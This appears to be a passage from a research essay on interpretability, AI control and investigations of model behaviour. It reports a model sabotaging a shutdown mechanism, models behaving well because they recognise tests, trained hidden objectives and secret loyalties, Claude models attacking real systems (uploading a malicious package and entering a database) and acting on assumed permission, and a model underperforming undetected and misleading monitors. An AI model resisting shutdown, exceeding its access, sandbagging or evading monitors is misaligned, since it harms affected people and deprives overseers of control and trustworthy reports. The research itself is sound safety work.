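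Another task could be controlled without identifying a mechanism or reading the model's activations. An assistant receives requests to read, change or delete files, some of which exceed the user's permissions, and a controller can block 10% of requests and send another 10% for review. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations separated authorised from unauthorised requests perfectly, but its loss was 3.33 because it did not account for how much harm each request could do. Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the request cut the loss to 2.16. Multiplying the model's own output scores by severity instead gave a loss of 1.744, compared with 1.740 for a controller given the right answers.

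### Useful tasks or full understanding

The disagreement over what control shows has become a disagreement over what interpretability researchers should do. Smith and others at Google DeepMind want them to judge their work by proxy tasks, whose objective results track progress towards a goal nobody can yet test directly, such as preventing future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. They recommend starting with the simplest methods that might work, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and developing new ones only when those fail.

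Their main evidence is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team improved how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations for a given number of active features, but couldn't say what a lower error meant for understanding a model. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. They had expected probes built on a few interpretable features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget information. The team still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but gave them a lower priority.

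Erramilli reports similar results. In one test, monitors looked for hidden backdoors in submitted code. Backdoors were present in 1% of submissions, and only 2% of submissions could be audited. A probe using 127 autoencoder features from Qwen2.5-7B missed 4.67 backdoors on average, while a probe using all 3,584 entries of the activation missed 2.05. This comparison may understate the autoencoder's performance, because it had only about half as many active features as its documentation reports. On Qwen3.5-9B, the averages were 12.7 and 6.6, although that autoencoder came from a different version of the model.

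A feature that makes a poor probe may still help explain decisions, since probing and explanation are different tasks. But if the features matched the concepts that a model relies on, one would expect classifiers built on them to perform better on unfamiliar data. That prediction failed, which does matter for explanation.

Anthropic's similar shift, which Lindsey described on 3 December 2026, leaves room for basic research on how models think and generalise. Anthropic's reasons differ somewhat from DeepMind's. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants better monitoring of activations. The team also investigates the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which requires explanation, because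 engineers who steer a model away from a behaviour without learning what set it off have not found its root cause.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, defends the older goal of understanding networks completely. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the picture that builds up can mislead. With a proper debugger, a programmer often sees at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao also compares fixes that nobody understands to switching settings on broken software until it works again. Such a fix can stop working without warning, which is a serious problem if future models differ a lot from present ones.

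Gao accepts measurement as a way to test explanations. Researchers can replace activations with ones predicted from an explanation, or remove everything outside a circuit, and see how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, which Gao takes as a reason to work towards harder tests of rigour. Gao cites OpenAI's specially trained sparse models as evidence of progress. In these models, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels explain a behaviour roughly as complex as GPT-2's choice of a name. The GPT-2 circuit for that choice has more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels.

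Smith and others disagree with Gao about what should count as success. They would judge even ambitious research by what it achieves on tasks rather than by how closely an approximation fits.

A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether full understanding is possible, since a model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind. The commenter argued that even a perfect answer to one question about the model would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns that answer, and saw little reason to call the project ambitious if a fairly robust answer is good enough. This objection seems right for questions about everything a model might do. It is less of an obstacle to explaining one decision, because structure that has no effect on a prompt can't overturn an explanation of what the model did on that prompt.

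Critics of the DeepMind approach worry that researchers will pursue scores at the expense of understanding. One commenter on DeepMind's post thought this had already happened in AI research, when the field put the study of cognition on hold to improve results that were easier to measure. Another, replying to Gao, noted that training a model against a signal from its activations favors changes that hide what the signal detects. This commenter suspected that deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers correct a problem at its source.

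Smith and others accept part of this. They warn that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception. But they reply that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher can make a prediction that would be false if her explanation were wrong, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) finds something right and something missing on each side, and also credits the pragmatic camp with recognising that progress has to be grounded in actual behaviour and data.

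Smith and others list superposition among the obstacles to the ambitious goal of reverse engineering. Cammarata argues in a 2026 essay that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If Cammarata is right, reverse engineering is more promising than it seemed in 2025. Researchers would still have to test whether the neurons they can label account for a given decision.

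Testing predictions is a good answer to the worry about scores, as long as rival explanations predict something different. Smith and others give the example of the claim that refusal depends on a single direction, which predicts that removing the direction will make a model comply with harmful requests. In the case of the refused login-page request, the model may have misclassified the request as an attack. Or it may have correctly identified the user as the site's owner and refused anyway, because it had learned to refuse anything involving login pages. Removing the refusal direction would make it help in both cases, whereas suppressing its representation of an attack, and leaving the refusal direction alone, should make it help only if it had misclassified the request.

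## What internal evidence added in investigations of real model behaviour

In five investigations from 2025 and 2026, researchers had to explain why a model acted as it did, and none managed to trace a circuit for the behaviour. One team found the cause by reading the model's reasoning and rewriting the prompt. The other four also examined the model's internals, with results that ranged from useful to inconclusive.

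### Gemini's resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that several models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. This might have reflected a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the behaviour without examining the models' internals.

In the version of the test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a user tells Gemini 2.5 Pro to fetch maths problems by running a command repeatedly and to submit all the answers at the end. The third problem comes with a warning that running the command again will shut the machine down. The team counted the model as complying only if it ran the command straight away, which it did in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the first message said that such a warning might come and that the model must allow the shutdown,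 it complied in 84% of runs.

Gemini's written reasoning after the warning suggested an explanation. Whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its work. The team then told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, and it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still did so when they added that a newer model would replace it.

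A model with a weak survival drive could also obey such a clear order, so the team's control experiment is better evidence. They restored the original instructions but sent the shutdown message only after the model had submitted its answers. A survival drive would still have given the model a reason to resist, but Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, so the true rate of resistance in this setting is probably below 0.3%.

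One commenter objected that Gemini had still worked out that a shutdown would interfere with its goal and acted on this, which is the pattern that worries safety researchers. Developers can't write an instruction for every situation in which a harmful step would help a model finish its task. One reply was that this reasoning about one task differs from a general tendency to preserve itself, and that the results gave no evidence of the latter. The two sides agree on why Gemini resisted in this test but disagree about what it would do elsewhere, and a circuit for this one behaviour probably wouldn't settle that.

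The explanation doesn't account for how much the wording matters. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, reports that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their rules. Gemini's reasoning also often mentioned a possible trick. Among the runs in which it failed to comply, its reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of those without advance notice and 89% of those with it.

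### Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran an audit that focused mainly on this kind of suspicion. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report, the model took no harmful action in any of 100 invented scenarios that gave it a motive and an opportunity. But more than 80% of the time it also wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

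Anthropic could not reliably judge the model by discarding the runs in which it mentioned a test, because it might have recognised a test in other runs without saying so. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare the model early in its final training with the finished version. Features for fake or fictional content were among those that had become more active on test scenarios.

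They then subtracted 14 directions from the activations, one at a time. Ten were features from the autoencoder. The other four came from pairs of contrasting texts, such as one that described the assistant as being tested and one that described it as having a conversation. Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. The most effective raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 8–9%, but most had an effect of 5 percentage points or less, and some had none.

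The largest increases are unlikely to be due to chance or to the disturbance itself, because subtracting ten random features of the same size produced no harmful actions.

In one scenario, the model learns that it has been leaking a company's techniques to students and that it could delete the files before an inspection. The unmodified model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic subtracted one of the testing directions, the model deleted them. Anthropic always took the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the difference. This is some evidence that the unmodified model had recognised the test without saying so, and that this contributed to its refusal. However, the altered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even when Claude misbehaves without an intervention. Subtracting the direction may simply have made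 it reason less well.

Test recognition explains only part of the model's good behaviour. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, subtracting the directions led to harmful actions in a few percent of cases at most, compared with over 40% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, it led to none. On the original 100 prompts, Sonnet 4 acted harmfully about 11% of the time. With so few prompts, that is too close to 9% to show a real difference, but most of the directions left Sonnet 4.5 well below that. In an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 whose behaviour varied more, the strength of the features without any intervention only weakly predicted which runs would be harmful.

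The audit also did not show how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic suggests that it may remind the model of its ethical principles. More worryingly, the model may behave well to fool its evaluators. The researchers found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown, but acknowledge that this doesn't rule out deception. Subtracting a testing direction could increase harmful behaviour under either explanation. The researchers suggest that tracing circuits might reveal the mechanism. The issue remains open for newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

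### Looking for a hidden objective

Investigators normally can't check their explanation of a model's behaviour against a known answer. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created an exception in 2025 by training a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They then asked four teams, who didn't know about this training, to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and they used sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed.

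The outcome shows that access helped, but not how much the internal evidence contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. None of those teams needed a circuit, though Lindsey and colleagues did draw an attribution graph for the model that recommended chocolate for soup, which had an objective of this kind. They were studying how a known objective affected the model's answers.

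A larger experiment compares the tools better. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than a human team, investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

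With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text rather than in its usual role as an assistant. Without the second model's varied openings, the technique was no better than chat.

Tools that used the models' internals did less well. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders hardly helped on any type of model, and steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

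These figures measure what one agent could do with the tools, and a skilled person might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored a tool, failed to separate useful output from noise, or had the right evidence but didn't form a hypothesis from it. The agent also only had to find a persistent tendency, which is easier than explaining a particular answer.

### Web agents that invent page elements

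A web agent asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, when it could have clicked a link marked "Shop". *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of mistake in Qwen2.5-7B as it used live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list.

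The invented actions often involved elements with names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find". These names suggest a partial explanation, that the model may have chosen a strategy without checking whether the page allowed it.

Before the model wrote anything, a probe could predict whether its next action would be invented, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. Steering the model along a similar probe's direction as it began to name the page element corrected 85% of the invented actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented ones would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. A corrected action was on the list, but it might still have been useless for the task.

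Aghzal and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model responsible, but the best of many combinations of attention heads and feed-forward blocks corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Amplifying a single feed-forward block tenfold could make the model invent an element named with a string of nonsense characters, but its natural mistakes were plausible names such as "Search make, model, or keyword". A researcher who counted only the invalid actions the intervention produced would have blamed the block for a failure it didn't normally cause.

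Activation patching was difficult because no two web pages differ in only one respect. The researchers tried to make matched pairs of prompts by deleting the model's chosen action from the list, but the model then invented an action only 38% of the time. The model's information also came from different sources. Scrambling the list disrupted a valid choice when the model had no other source for it, but in about half of the valid steps the model had used the same element before and could copy it from the record of its earlier actions. A circuit running from the list to the answer would therefore account for only some of the model's choices.

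When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list from JSON format to numbered lines, the probe became much less accurate and steering much less effective. So the direction didn't simply represent a decision to invent an element. The early probe result is also weaker evidence of a decision than it looks, because the probe could be detecting pages on which the model is likely to fail. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the tools can predict and correct the mistake but can't explain how the model makes it.

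### Attacks on real systems

Anthropic had to withdraw the explanation that had the most serious consequences. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The models had to break into a fictional company's machines to retrieve a secret. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details leaked by one of them to enter a company's database.

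Anthropic first said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its chain of thought. Anthropic later wrote in a fuller assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the attack, without the surrounding conversation. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. The model could recognise the evidence, but the context biased its interpretation.

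The researchers edited the record of the attack and let the model continue from there. When they added signs of a real system just before it committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. If it had attacked only because it was sure everything was simulated, these doubts should have made it more cautious. It gave up its planned route to the upload only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

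The model's own earlier actions also seem to have made it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

The same method gave a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. Opus 4.7 wrote openly that the company was real. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed how often the model continued to access the company's system (67% of runs, compared with 69%). A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have attacked because it assumed it had permission.

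Anthropic also applied natural language autoencoders to Mythos 5's activations. At 234 steps, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. At 44 of those steps (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text did. Another tool compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. It detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation and at 8.2% of positions in comparable sentences, although the model hadn't written any such words there.

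Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive, which seems right. Autoencoder descriptions can include invented details. In one description, a "real" payment page had loaded while the model wrote that the page was simulated, but this might describe the page rather than the model's belief about it. According to some descriptions of its answers to later questions, the model was building a justification for continuing. As Anthropic points out, the model was writing an argument for continuing, so these descriptions might only reflect the text. A comparison for another model in the incidents is a little more convincing. The researchers found repeated signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which that model continued, and no reliable signs in answers in which it stopped.

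Even without the internal evidence, Anthropic could have concluded that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way and was reckless. The internal evidence bears mainly on whether the model privately doubted what it wrote, but doesn't settle the question. Anthropic also looked for a cause in the model's training and found no single one. Extra training on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure reduced biased reasoning, and Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave such tasks out of Mythos 5's training.

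### Where internal evidence was needed

| Investigation | Most informative test | Contribution of internal evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moving the shutdown to after the task | None | Why wording matters so much |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Subtracting directions for tests | Showed that these directions affect behaviour | How recognising a test changes a decision |
| Auditing game | Comparing the teams' answers with the known objective | Helped teams that also had the training data | How much it helped by itself |
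| Web agents | Steering along a probe's direction | Predicted and corrected most mistakes | What makes the model invent an element |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Adding evidence that the internet was real | Gave hints of unwritten doubts | Why it read the evidence as it did |

A single direction was enough to change behaviour in the audit of Sonnet 4.5 and in the study of web agents. For Gemini and Opus 4.7, changing the text was enough to show what the decision depended on, because investigators could state in the prompt which instruction took priority or who had given permission. It is harder to control through the prompt whether a model represents its situation as a test, because it may classify a scenario as a test even when the designers consider it realistic. Changing the activations is most useful in cases like this.

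Circuits are missing partly because some of the questions didn't require them. To find out whether a model would have behaved differently had it not suspected a test, an investigator needs some way to change the suspicion, but doesn't need to know every step from suspicion to action. However, the gaps in the table for Sonnet 4.5 and the web agents do concern those steps. Of the five investigations, only the web study reports a serious attempt to find the components responsible, so the others provide little evidence about whether a circuit could have filled the gap.

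### Reasoning that models don't write down

Gemini's written reasoning pointed the researchers to the cause of its behaviour. This approach will become less useful if future models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how much models can already do in this way. With their co-authors, they had 14 models answer questions from 43 sets of tests without writing any reasoning first. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time $t$ that a person typically needs for a question. Such a curve has the form

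$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length of question that it gets right half the time. If $h$ is 3 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the model answers a 12-minute question correctly 20% of the time.

Ward and colleagues measured what models could do without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, and at that rate would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. The estimates are rough, partly because a language model supplied many of the human times. Ward and colleagues don't claim that current models hide their reasoning.

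In 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached the no-CoT time horizon that had been forecast for the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. On the earlier trend, going from 3 minutes to 30 would have taken more than three years. The figure for Astra is uncertain because the model answers nearly all of the test questions correctly.

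At first, Subramani suspected that Astra had seen the test questions during training, and so wrote new ones that required several steps. The answer to one was a chemical element. To find it, the model had to recall the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and use the total as the atomic number. Harder versions replaced the name Belgrade with a description, so the model had to identify the city first.

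| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Both models answered immediately, and OpenAI's system recorded no reasoning tokens. The results make memorised answers an unlikely explanation, though Subramani wrote only 24 prompts and ran most of them 20 times. The results also show a limit, since a person who knew the facts could answer even the last version in a couple of minutes.

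Researchers don't agree on why Astra improved so much. Subramani suspects that it is a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers more than once. Subramani also reports that OpenAI attributes the change to greater intelligence. The machine learning writer Raschka questions whether looping is related to hidden reasoning.

The reasoning Astra does write is also less revealing. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, although OpenAI saw no evidence that it hid reasoning in coded text. Extensive reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as the Mythos 5 incident shows. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain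 of thought, which led it to treat the targets as simulated. The same monitor flagged about half of the actions when the chain of thought was removed.

Ward and colleagues think that three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning could be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test. Investigators could still change the prompt and see whether the behaviour changed, since that doesn't depend on honest reasoning, but they would have less evidence about which changes to try. Features and activation descriptions could supply ideas, as the autoencoder did in the audit of Sonnet 4.5, but they aren't yet a dependable replacement for honest reasoning. The models in AuditBench also rarely disclosed what they were hiding, and the agent investigating them learned more from a wide variety of prompts than from any tool that examined their internals.
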